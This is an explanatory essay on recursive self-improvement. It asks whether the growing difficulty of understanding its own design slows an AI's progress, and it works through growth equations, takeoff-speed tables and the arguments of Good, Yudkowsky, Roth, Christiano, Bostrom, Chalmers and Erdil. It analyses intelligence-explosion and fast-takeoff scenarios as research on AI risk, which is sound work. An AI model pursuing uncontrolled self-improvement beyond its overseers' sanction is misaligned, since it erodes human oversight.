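# Does the Difficulty of Understanding Its Own Design Limit a Self-Improving AI?

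## The question and the ideas it needs

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or builds its successor, and the improved system then does the next round better. Researchers have discussed it since the 1960s as a possible cause of very fast progress in AI. Whether it would be fast depends on two opposing effects. A more capable system is a better designer, but it is usually also more complicated, and so harder for any designer, including itself, to understand and redesign. Each round gets easier if design skill grows faster than this difficulty, but if the difficulty grows faster, the rounds get harder and the process may slow down or stop. Skill could also stay only slightly ahead of difficulty, in which case progress would speed up very gradually.

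The case for the first effect goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument leaves this report's question open, because even if a machine designs better than people do, its own design may still be much harder for it to improve than people's designs were for them. Good connected design with understanding only for the first ultraintelligent machine, which he thought people could not build until they understood more about the brain or human thought. He expected machines to design all the later ones, and he declined to guess on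 what principles.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Companies and researchers use the term differently. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some AI companies apply it to any feedback from AI on the improvement of models, and others only to AI that does the work with full autonomy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a strict definition, quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), that requires a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of these feedback loops, uses the loosest definition, which includes cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out.

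The loose definition is more useful for asking whether understanding is a limit, because it doesn't assume the answer. By that definition, a weak form of self-improvement has been running for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Los Angeles Times that people already use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. The strict form has not arrived, at least in public. In the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that several leading labs report AI writing most of their new code, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

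In *From Grind to Grasp*, Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind puts the puzzle in a form that one could in principle measure (Sunehag, 2026). Sunehag asks whether a system's successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work than the system needed for its own. Suppose the first improvement takes 100 units of work, the next comparable one 80, and the one after that 64. Each system is then better than the last at improving the system, and if such gains continue with later systems, Sunehag calls it recursive self-improvement. A sequence of 100, 150, 225 would not count, because each improvement takes more work than the last.

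Progress can still accelerate in calendar time when a sequence fails this test. Sunehag points out that this can happen if the available resources grow faster than the work needed for comparable improvements. In the failing sequence above, suppose that the lab can do 10 units of work a month in the first round, 20 in the second and 40 in the third, because it has bought more computers and each model helps to run more experiments. The three improvements then take 10 months, 7.5 months and about 5.6 months, although each needs more work than the one before. Evidence that AI research is getting harder therefore does not settle whether AI progress is slowing, nor does faster progress show that the systems have become easier to improve.

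### Measuring growth

Growth models measure the pace of this process by the growth of a single number, A, which they call capability, but authors mean different things by it. Some mean intelligence, and others mean computing efficiency, which is easier to define. A system is more efficient if it needs less computation to reach a given level of performance. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of AI progress beyond human level, estimates that this efficiency has recently improved by roughly a factor of three per year. At that rate, a result that took 900 units of computation one year would take 300 the next year and 100 the year after.

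Intelligence has no agreed scale, and the choice of scale can affect whether progress looks linear or exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess programs, which researchers usually rate in Elo points. Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten. If a program's rating goes from 2000 to 2400 to 2800, its progress is linear in Elo points and exponential in odds, and both descriptions are correct. A claim that AI is improving exponentially therefore means little unless its author specifies the measure.

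Given some such measure, the doubling time is how long capability takes to double. A system that scores 1, 2, 4 and 8 at yearly readings has a doubling time of one year. Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays the same. At 10% a month, 100 becomes 110, then 121, then about 133. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate rises. With 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third, 100 becomes 110, then 132, then about 172. As the rate keeps rising, each doubling takes less time than the one before, for instance two years, then one year, then six months.

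Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people call it fast or slow according to how long it lasts. Its length depends on how much growth accelerates. Suppose "far beyond" means a thousandfold increase in capability, or about ten doublings, and the first doubling takes a year. Takeoff then lasts ten years if every doubling takes a year, about eight if each takes 5% less time than the last, and just under two if each takes half as long as the last. Growth is superexponential in the last two cases, but the 5% case is much closer to exponential growth than to an explosion, at least over this range. In the common growth equation, dA/dt = kA^(1+ε), ε measures this acceleration. It is zero for exponential growth and only slightly above zero in the 5% case.

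So it isn't enough to ask whether skill outruns difficulty. The size of the margin matters about as much.

### What a system's "own design" is

A conventional computer program's design is its code, and anyone who understands the code understands the program. Today's AI systems are neural networks that learned most of their abilities from data, and their "own design" can mean at least three things.

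An AI's design can mean the recipe: the code and procedure that people use to train the network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides it into an architecture (the layout of the network's calculations), a dataset, a task (the score that training tries to improve) and a learning rule (the formula that adjusts the network at each step). All four are explicit. The core of the recipe is also short. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote a script of about 200 lines that trains and runs a small GPT-style language model. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) quotes his comment in the file: "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency."

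That comment makes the job look easier than it is. AI companies devote much of their work to efficiency, and the code that trains a leading model is far longer than Karpathy's script. When he later set an AI agent to improve 630 lines of training code, he conceded that the task is "a lot more complex at scale" (Fortune, 2026). Still, a competent engineer or a current AI system can read such code.

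"Design" can also mean the weights, the numbers that training sets. A large model can have trillions of them. They encode most of the system's abilities, and nobody writes them by hand. Simon and colleagues stress that a researcher with access to a network can record every weight and every intermediate value in its calculations. But the numbers come without labels, and a separate field, interpretability, tries to work out what they jointly compute.

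The last sense is a theory of why the recipe yields the abilities. Engineers would most like to have this theory, because it would let them predict what a change to the recipe will do, but it is mostly missing. Simon and colleagues write that researchers found today's training methods largely by trial and error, and that no unified scientific framework explains why the methods work. They attribute the difficulty to complexity, because although all the parts are visible, their interactions are very hard to calculate. They argue that a theory is nonetheless beginning to emerge. They expect it to predict coarse averages, such as how well a network will perform, rather than account for every weight.

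The weights, the recipe and the theory differ enormously in how hard they are to understand, and one can get harder without the others doing so. A successor with ten times as many weights might come from almost the same code, so its weights would be more complicated to redesign but its recipe hardly would. Nobody yet knows whether the theory gets harder as systems grow. A good theory of training might cover small and large networks alike, or each new generation might behave in ways that call for new theory. The self-understanding that matters for improvement is knowing how one's own design produces one's abilities well enough to predict what a change would do. Neither reading the recipe nor listing the weights is enough for that.

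### Rewriting oneself and building a successor

What a system has to understand also depends on whether it is modifying itself or building a successor. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement narrowly, as a system taking part in modifying itself, keeping the modifications, and using the revised version both to do its work and to make further improvements. These modifications could include changes to the model's weights, or be limited to the surrounding program that feeds the model its prompts, runs its tools and checks its answers. Building a successor usually means designing a new training run that produces a new set of weights.

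The classic argument does not need the first job, though popular accounts tend to picture it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets Good's idea as a feedback process in technological development that can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing infrastructure together, without any single program rewriting its own code. Genewein and colleagues likewise use the "self" in self-improvement to mean only that the process feeds back into itself, regardless of what the system knows about its own workings. Karpathy's experiment with the 630 lines fits neither job exactly because, as Fortune described it, the agent was adjusting the training code and starting settings of a different, much smaller model.

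A system that modifies its own weights directly has to work on something as complicated as itself. A system that builds a successor has to predict what a training recipe will produce, or run it and see, and it could do this while understanding very little about its own weights. But knowledge of one generation's design may be a poor guide to the next. In the Harvard Gazette, Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, compared the process to a parent creating a child that then creates a child of its own, and noted that descendants a few generations on might differ a good deal from the systems that started the line.

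### Three views

Opinion on how self-understanding affects the pace of improvement falls roughly into three camps.

- Self-understanding sets off rapid growth, because a system that understands its own design can improve its capacity to improve as well as its performance on tasks, an idea that *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the "seed AI" of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.
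- Self-understanding is a lasting brake, because each better design is harder to understand than the last; the essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* makes the more general argument that the effort each improvement requires will probably rise along with capability, so that the feedback loop may die down.
- Self-understanding is hardly needed, because an AI can try many changes, measure the results and keep whatever works, much as human researchers have done so far.

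The first two camps agree that understanding drives progress, but they disagree about whether a system's ability to understand designs grows faster than the difficulty of understanding them. The third camp denies that progress depends on understanding. It thinks any limit will come from the computing power and time that trials require, and from the quality of the tests that separate real improvements from false ones.

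It will be hard to decide between these views from the speed of progress alone. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions two reasons a self-improving system might slow down. It might be running out of room for improvement as it approaches some optimum, or its growing size or complexity might be making further improvement harder. The middle camp has only the second reason in mind, but the two could look the same on a graph of capability over time.

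## What growth slightly faster than exponential looks like

In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^(1+ε), A is capability and dA/dt is the speed at which it grows. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^ε. If ε is zero, A^ε is always 1, so the rate stays at k. As capability grows, the rate rises if ε is positive and falls if ε is negative.

### Solving the equation

To get capability as a function of time, collect the terms in A on one side, which gives A^(−1−ε) dA = k dt, and integrate from a starting capability of 1 at time zero. For ε = 0 the left side integrates to ln A. So ln A = kt, or A = e^(kt), which is exponential growth with a constant doubling time of about 0.69/k. For any other ε the left side integrates to (1 − A^(−ε))/ε. Setting that equal to kt and rearranging gives

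A(t) = (1 − εkt)^(−1/ε)

When ε is negative, capability grows as a power of time. With ε = −1 it follows the straight line 1 + kt, and with ε = −0.5 it follows (1 + 0.5kt)^2, which grows roughly as the square of time. Growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

When ε is positive, the bracket starts at 1 and shrinks to zero at t = 1/(εk). Capability is a negative power of the bracket, so it reaches infinity at the same moment. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) show in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* that if ε is above zero and capability always grows at least as fast as in the equation, it reaches infinity no later than t = 1/(εk). If ε is zero or negative and k stays bounded, capability never reaches infinity.

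People who use such models don't generally expect infinite capability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* takes the singularity to mean that something outside the model must take over before that date. This may have happened with world economic output. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano lists how long output has taken to double since AD 0. The first eight doublings took 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. Anyone extrapolating in 1975 would have expected the next doubling within 15 years, but it took 20, and the one after that was slower still.

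In this solution, each doubling of capability takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the last, however high capability already is. Going from A to 2A takes a time of A^(−ε)(1 − 2^(−ε))/(εk), and replacing A with 2A to get the time for the next doubling multiplies this by 2^(−ε). With ε = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, ε is about 0.07.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, used a rule of this kind in one of its forecasting models. Each doubling of the length of task that AI can complete took 10% less time than the last, which makes ε about 0.15. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that these doubling times form a geometric series, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the time the first one takes. If the first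 doubling takes 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity after 45 months, even if AI can at first complete only tasks a nanosecond long.

That absurd-looking result follows only if the first doubling takes the same time regardless of where the curve starts. titotal grants that the curve could be defended as an approximation over a short period. The stronger objection is that "superexponential" can describe many curves, so the forecasters needed evidence for this one and for the 10% figure, to which their results were very sensitive.

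### How much difference a small exponent makes

Suppose the first doubling takes a year, whatever ε is. The table shows how long a million-fold gain (about twenty doublings) takes for several values of ε, with the time for a thousand-fold gain for comparison.

| ε | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Thousand-fold gain (years) | Million-fold gain (years) | Curve reaches infinity (years) |
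|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.07 | 13.9 | 41.5 | never |
| 0 | 1 | 10.0 | 19.9 | never |
| 0.01 | 0.993 | 9.7 | 18.7 | 145 |
| 0.1 | 0.933 | 7.4 | 11.2 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With ε = 1, almost all the doublings happen at the very end. The twentieth takes about a minute. No real process of training and testing AI systems could go that fast, so the equation would have failed well before then. With ε = 0.1, the twentieth doubling takes a little over three months. The acceleration is gradual, but all twenty doublings together still take almost nine years less than they would with exponential growth.

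With ε = 0.01, growth is effectively exponential over any range that matters in practice. The million-fold gain takes nearly nineteen years, about fifteen months less than under exponential growth. The curve reaches its singularity only after 145 years, long after capability would have passed any level the model was meant for.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes growth just on either side of exponential. With an exponent of 0.999, capability grows as the thousandth power of time, and with an exponent of 1.001, it reaches a singularity. Starting from 1, the two solutions are (1 + kt/1000)^1000 and (1 − kt/1000)^(−1000). Both are nevertheless close approximations to e^(kt), just as interest compounded a thousand times is close to interest compounded continuously. If k is such that the exponential doubles every year, the singularity is more than 1,400 years away, and after twenty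 years, when capability has grown about a million-fold, both curves are still within roughly 10% of the exponential.

So the mathematical categories (polynomial, exponential, singular) describe what the curves do eventually, but near the boundary between categories they are little help in predicting the next twenty doublings. The change in the percentage growth rate over the range of interest is more informative. Over a thousand-fold gain, that rate rises by about 7% if ε is 0.01 and doubles if ε is 0.1.

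A 7% change would be very hard to detect. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating the exponent by plotting the logarithm of the speed of improvement against the logarithm of capability and measuring the slope, which here is 1+ε. If ε is 0.01, an analyst has to distinguish a slope of 1.01 from a slope of 1 using noisy benchmark scores. The analyst also doesn't know k beforehand, so a slightly faster exponential can account for much of the difference.

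An argument over real data shows how easily the two shapes get confused. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that a curve with a singularity in the near future fitted these measurements better than an exponential did. A commenter then noticed that the post had fitted the singular curve to the raw numbers but the exponential to their logarithms. This made the comparison unfair, because fitting raw numbers gives most of the weight to the few largest, most recent values. A reply, *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential model*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same measurements. A curve whose singularity is 145 years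 away would be even harder to tell from an exponential than the one in this dispute.

### Ability to understand against difficulty of understanding

Nothing in the equation so far refers to understanding. Here is a simple way to put it in. Suppose that a system's ability to understand designs rises as A^p, and that the difficulty of understanding its own current design rises as A^q. Suppose also that it finds useful improvements at a rate proportional to ability divided by difficulty, which is A^(p−q). Finally, suppose that gains are proportional, meaning that each improvement raises capability by a fixed percentage and not by a fixed amount. The growth rate in percentage terms is then kA^(p−q), and multiplying by A gives

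dA/dt = kA^(1+p−q)

So ε = p − q. In this model, "slightly superexponential" means that the ability to understand designs grows only slightly faster than the difficulty of understanding them.

Take p = 1 and q = 0.9. Each time capability doubles, the system becomes twice as good at understanding designs, but its own design becomes 1.87 times as hard to understand, so it finds improvements about 7% faster. After a million-fold gain in capability, it is a million times as good at understanding designs, but its own design is about 250,000 times as hard to understand, so improvements come only four times as fast. Nearly all of the extra ability has gone into keeping up with the extra difficulty. Progress still accelerates, as in the table's row for ε = 0.1.

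Only the difference between p and q affects the shape of the curve. A system with p = 3 and q = 2.9 follows the same curve as one with p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, if k is the same. Determining the sign of ε therefore requires evidence about both difficulty and skill, and modest errors in estimating p and q could give the wrong sign.

This model is only illustrative. There is no agreed unit for the ability to understand designs or for the difficulty of understanding them. The exponents might also change, since a system could run out of parts of its design that are easy to understand. And q depends on what the system has to understand. It could be close to zero if reading a short training recipe is enough, but much larger if the system has to work out what its weights compute.

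Published models contain similar subtractions, though not specifically about self-understanding. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* derives one from the economist Charles Jones's theory of how research produces growth. In Jones's equation, research output rises with the number of researchers to the power λ, which is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The equation also includes a penalty β because good ideas get harder to find. When AI systems are the researchers, research labour equals computing power multiplied by A, where A now stands for computing efficiency. If computing power stays fixed, the exponent is 1 + λ − β, so ε = λ − β. The penalty β covers every reason that ideas get harder to find, which would include the difficulty of understanding a more complicated design.

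*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a later model from the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, includes a similar comparison between skill and difficulty. Its measure of skill is "research taste", the ability to choose good research directions and learn from experiments. In its fastest takeoffs, better research taste alone makes each doubling of AI capabilities quicker than the last. That depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. A system could have excellent research taste without much insight into its own workings, so this comparison is analogous to p − q but is not evidence for its value.

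### Roth's toy model and the replies

The result depends heavily on the assumption of proportional gains, as an exchange from 2018 shows. In *Takeoff Speed: Simple Asymptotics in a Toy Model*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaron Roth tested the claim that self-improving AI would lead to exponential growth. He assumed that a system does research at a rate equal to its intelligence, I, and that its intelligence depends on the total research done so far, R. If I is proportional to R, both grow exponentially.

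Roth then let returns diminish, so that intelligence rises as R^a with a below 1. Growth is then polynomial. If a is 2/3, intelligence grows roughly as the square of time. If a is 1/2, it grows linearly, and if a is 1/3, it grows more and more slowly. When he made intelligence rise only as the logarithm of R, it was still below 17 after a million time steps. Roth concluded that an exponential explosion requires AI design to be one of the rare tasks in which returns don't diminish at all, and he thought this unlikely.

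The mathematics is right. In terms of the growth equation, Roth's model has ε = 1 − 1/a, which is negative whenever a is below 1. But if returns diminish slowly, polynomial growth can be nearly as fast as exponential growth, which makes the result less reassuring. With a = 0.99 and a first doubling of one year, a million-fold gain takes about 21 years, against 20 for an exponential. Roth noted that growth in this model is exponential only when a is exactly 1, and that any a above 1 leads to a singularity.

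In his reply, Christiano mostly disagreed with Roth about what counts as a normal return on research. Roth had treated "twice the research, twice the intelligence" as the extreme case with no diminishing returns, where each unit of research adds the same amount to intelligence however advanced the system already is. Christiano thought it more natural, and more common in practice, for each clever trick to improve efficiency by something like 10%. He pointed to semiconductors, where output and research spending have both grown exponentially, but output much faster. This corresponds to a value of a above 1.

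Growth depends heavily on whether gains are proportional or fixed. If every unit of research raises intelligence by a fixed percentage, and research is proportional to intelligence, then dI/dt is proportional to I^2. This gives ε = 1, the row of the table with the fastest growth. If the research needed for each 10% gain instead rises as I^q, the exponent falls to 2 − q, so ε = 1 − q. This is the model of ability and difficulty again, with p = 1. Growth from proportional gains therefore stays superexponential as long as difficulty rises more slowly than intelligence, whereas with fixed gains, as in Roth's model, any rise in difficulty makes growth slower than exponential.

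Roth accepted the point, writing that he hadn't thought of this and that linear feedback is more plausible if breakthroughs produce multiplicative gains. Multiplicative gains do seem the better assumption for computing efficiency, which engineers usually report in percentages or multiples. But the semiconductor example is only suggestive, because many things besides research spending changed over the same decades. Christiano also acknowledged that most published records of technological progress don't track the research that went into it.

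He also noted that Roth's model held the amount of hardware fixed. If better AI also leads to more computers, even research with steeply diminishing returns can produce a singularity in a standard growth model. Christiano thought such growth might take years rather than weeks, because someone has to build the machines.

Other commenters raised the same problem of scale as with chess ratings, since nothing in Roth's model determines whether I or its logarithm is the real measure of intelligence. One suggested measuring capability by accumulated research, since it represents what the system knows how to do. With a = 1/2, accumulated research grows as the square of time, while intelligence grows linearly. The boundary between slower-than-exponential and faster-than-exponential growth is a = 1 on either measure.

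Switching to a logarithmic scale can change whether growth counts as exponential, but it cannot create or remove a singularity. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, whenever a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

The size of ε, however, changes with the measure of capability. Suppose one researcher measures capability by A and another by B = A^10. The growth equation for B is then dB/dt = 10k·B^(1+ε/10). Progress that has ε = 1 on the first researcher's scale has ε = 0.1 on the second's, although the systems are the same and the singularity falls on the same date. Whether growth counts as only "slightly" superexponential therefore depends on the measure too.

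### Speed and acceleration are different things

Takeoff can be fast even when ε is small, because ε only governs how much growth accelerates. The initial growth rate depends on k. *Why AI may not foom*, an essay sceptical of sudden takeoff, compares the constant in a simple exponential model of self-improvement to the interest rate on a bank account, which determines how long the money takes to double. Two accounts can both grow exponentially while one doubles every month and the other every thirty years.

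All the times in the table are multiples of the first doubling time. If the first doubling takes a month instead of a year, a thousand-fold gain with ε = 0.01 takes less than ten months, which most people would call a fast takeoff. If the first doubling takes ten years, the same gain with ε = 1 takes about twenty years, and very little seems to happen in the first ten. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would arrive every year, which could be dangerous.

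Some forecasters therefore estimate the two separately. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* has one parameter for the initial speed-up when AI takes over AI research and another for whether progress then accelerates.

Ege Erdil explains the distinction in terms of units in *Hyperbolic takeoff*, an essay for the forecasting site Metaculus. The speed constant is a rate, so its value changes if time is measured in seconds instead of years, whereas the exponent has no units. If the whole of human history had run a thousand times faster, k would be a thousand times larger, but ε would be the same. Erdil infers that very different self-improving systems might share an exponent. For example, a civilisation of people and a population of AI systems could have the same exponent even if the first developed over millennia and the second over months.

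He took an exponent of ε ≈ 0.5 from a fit to the history of world output and estimated k for AI from 2021 figures. Annual revenue from AI software was then about $50 billion and rising by about $10 billion a year, on investment of around $100 billion. With money expressed as a fraction of world output and time in years, this gave k ≈ 3, compared with about 0.05 for human history. If AI able to replace human labour arrived immediately, and the whole world economy went into improving it, the singularity would come after 1/(0.5 × 3) years, or eight months. With the historical value of k and the same exponent, it would take forty years.

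These numbers are very rough because revenue is a poor proxy for capability, the figures predate today's AI industry, and Erdil called the assumption about the whole world economy "fishy". The exponent has no units, so it could be the same for people and AI, but this doesn't show that it is. Erdil gave a 50% chance that the singularity would come between one month and one year after such AI arrives. Most of that range came from his uncertainty about k and the size of the economy at the start, because he was fairly confident that the exponent was between 0.4 and 0.6.

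Erdil also considered a gradual transition, in which AI can at first replace only part of the human effort that goes into improving it. He models this by multiplying the exponent 1+ε by a factor ρ, which rises from near zero towards 1 as AI can replace more of that effort. Once AI's contribution is large compared with people's, growth is slower than exponential as long as the effective exponent, ρ(1+ε), is below 1. With ε = 0.5, growth becomes faster than exponential when ρ passes two thirds. The effective exponent would then rise gradually from 1 towards 1.5, so growth would be slightly faster than exponential for a while, even if it later became explosive. The length of that phase would depend on how quickly AI took over the remaining human work.

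## The view that self-understanding sets off rapid growth

An AI with self-understanding could choose improvements instead of searching for them by trial and error. People who expect this to set off rapid growth think that ε would then be large, not slightly above zero. Yudkowsky had this in mind when he wrote about a "seed AI", a program designed from the start to understand, modify and improve itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to his work in 2001. A seed AI does not have to begin as a brilliant designer, because its programmers do most of the work until its own improvements are good enough to lead to more.

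### Why history might be a poor guide

Yudkowsky's main argument in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008) is that almost nothing in Earth's past could redesign the process that designed it. Natural selection produced cats, which are far more complicated than natural selection, but cats did not improve natural selection. A few exceptions, such as sexual reproduction, changed how evolution searches for new designs, and evolution sped up afterwards.

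Yudkowsky sees the same pattern in human history. People invented writing and science, which improved their thinking, but they did so with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. Discovering Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, did not give its discoverer a brain that follows it. He calls the brain a "protected" level because it makes improvements but is never rewritten by them. A fully self-improving AI would have no protected level. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to extend past growth curves into the future, since those curves show what unchanging designers achieved over time.

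Yudkowsky's argument for rapid growth requires the AI to understand itself. A weak AI would get nowhere, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. He expects the growth curve to change once the AI can improve itself with a full understanding of its own source code and design. *Hard Takeoff* (2008) sets the threshold at the ability to do AI theory as human researchers do, so that the AI could rewrite both a standard AI textbook and its own code. He guesses that an AI would reach this threshold at around human level, but says he does not much trust the guess.

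Yudkowsky uses chess as an example of why understanding might matter so much. Programs like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, search through enormous numbers of possible moves and need exponentially more computation for each equal gain in rating. Human players seem to gain rating roughly in proportion to the time they spend studying. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people learn the regularities of the game, so they have far less to search. An AI that knew the regularities of its own design might likewise avoid the computation that blind search requires. However, the claim about human players was one reader's observation, and the rules of chess don't get more complicated as the player improves.

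Yudkowsky also had to answer people who think each improvement in intelligence will take exponentially more effort than the last. His evidence comes from human evolution, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) sets it out at more length. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It didn't take an enormous brain either. People have roughly four times as much cortex as chimpanzees and get much more than four times the practical benefit. He calls the comparison of intervals "incredibly oversimplified", but it counts against very steeply diminishing returns, at least up to human level. It is much weaker evidence about self-understanding. Evolution never had to understand a brain to improve it, so its record can't show how fast brains become harder to understand.

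### From Moore's Law to a singularity

*Sustained Strong Recursion*, another 2008 post by Yudkowsky, shows how feedback can turn exponential growth into a singularity. It starts from Moore's Law, which is strictly about the number of transistors on a chip, but Yudkowsky uses it loosely to mean that computer speed doubles every eighteen months. In suitable units, speed s is then e^t, where t is calendar time.

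The calendar doesn't improve the chips, however. Researchers do, and what matters is how long they have worked on the problem. So Yudkowsky writes s = e^y, where y is the time that the researchers experience. For human researchers y and t are the same, and both equations fit the historical record equally well. But suppose that the researchers are themselves software, running on the newest chips. When the chips are s times as fast, the researchers live through s years in each calendar year. So dy/dt = s, which gives

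dy/dt = e^y

Collecting the terms in y gives e^(−y) dy = dt, and integrating gives y = −ln(C − t), where C depends on the starting point. The speed s is e^y, or 1/(C − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches C. In terms of speed, the equation is ds/dt = s^2, which is the growth equation with ε = 1.

Each doubling takes eighteen months of the researchers' time, but they run twice as fast after each one. On the calendar, the doublings therefore take eighteen months, then nine, then four and a half, and all of them fit into three years. (If speed rises smoothly instead of jumping at each doubling, they fit into about 26 months.)

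Yudkowsky did not offer this as a forecast. Physical limits would end the process, and in *Hard Takeoff* he says he isn't claiming growth would literally follow dy/dt = e^y. He also thought the example avoids the most interesting question, because its researchers get faster but no smarter. They don't need to understand themselves either, since the curve would go to infinity even if they knew as little about their own workings as people know about their brains. The economist Robin Hanson, who was debating him, objected that the model leaves out things that even the simplest standard growth models include.

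The derivation also depends on how weak the feedback was before. Yudkowsky assumed that computers contributed little to chip research in 2008. He guessed that the doubling time would have changed by only about a month if Intel's engineers had been limited to ten-year-old machines or given machines from ten years in the future. A reader who had worked at Intel disagreed, saying that chip design depended heavily on simulation and that progress was probably close to proportional to computing power. If he was right, chip research already had a fairly strong feedback loop and still produced only exponential growth. Rising difficulty could explain that, and it might hold back a self-improving AI too.

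### Could growth be only slightly faster than exponential?

Yudkowsky thinks a gradual takeoff is unlikely. He argues in *Hard Takeoff* that a process feeding back into itself so strongly should either peter out quickly or explode. A gradual takeoff would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. In the earlier model of ability and difficulty, p and q would have to be almost equal.

Yudkowsky once put a version of this to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, asking why Moore's Law should stay on its old trend after machines vastly more capable than people had taken over the research. As Yudkowsky tells it, Kurzweil suggested on the spot that the problem might get harder at the same rate as the machines got better at solving it. This is the case p = q, which gives exponential growth. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match.

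If the two rates are unrelated, a near match would be a coincidence. But the range of conditions that would produce a gradual takeoff may be wider than Yudkowsky suggests. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* pointed out that the speed constant in his equation for compound interest can take any value, with no natural line between slow and fast. Another argued that someone who can't predict the path of a takeoff can't call a gradual one unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that one can estimate how small a target is without knowing exactly where an asteroid will go. His reply works if the possible paths are spread widely, which his critics doubted.

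By 2013 he was treating the question as more open. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, in which neutrons set off reactions that release more neutrons. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to less than one new neutron, and grows if it leads to more than one. He named three possibilities for AI: an intelligence "fizzle", an intelligence "combustion" that speeds up the economy gradually, and an intelligence "explosion". He attributed roughly the combustion view to Hanson.

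The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a multiplication factor of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same factor on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example shows that a process barely above its critical value can be manageable or catastrophic, depending on how quickly one round follows another. The reactor's multiplication factor is not the growth exponent, however, because a reactor grows exponentially.

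### Bostrom's equation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more general form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Thorstad (2022) explains in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit.

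At first, people supply all the effort. Bostrom supposes that their effort, c, stays roughly constant and that the system's intelligence, I, doubles every eighteen months. For constant effort to produce exponential growth, recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I, so that dI/dt = cI. Later the system becomes a capable designer and contributes effort in proportion to its own intelligence. Total effort is then c + I, and with suitable units

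dI/dt = I(c + I)

While I is much smaller than c, growth is close to exponential. Once I is much larger than c, the equation is close to dI/dt = I^2, so ε approaches 1. Counting from the point when the system contributes as much as people do, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

The system's new role as designer isn't enough to produce the singularity, because growth would be only exponential if recalcitrance were constant. The singularity comes from recalcitrance that falls as 1/I. This is equivalent to the assumption of proportional gains from Christiano's reply to Roth, with difficulty that does not rise at all (q = 0), rather than a claim that better designs are easier to improve. Slightly superexponential growth would need recalcitrance to fall much more slowly. If it fell as I^(−0.1), ε would be 0.1.

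### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity* (2012), a reply to critics of his earlier paper on the subject, David Chalmers identifies the assumption that he thinks the whole argument may depend on. This assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that among systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

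The thesis says nothing about time, so it doesn't imply an exponent until one adds how long each generation takes. It also matters whether δ is a fixed amount or a fixed percentage. If each system improves on its designer by the same δ, the possibilities are:

| Gain per generation | Every generation takes equally long | Generation time falls in proportion to intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | ε = −1 (linear) | ε = 0 (exponential) |
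| Fixed percentage | ε = 0 (exponential) | ε = 1 (singularity) |

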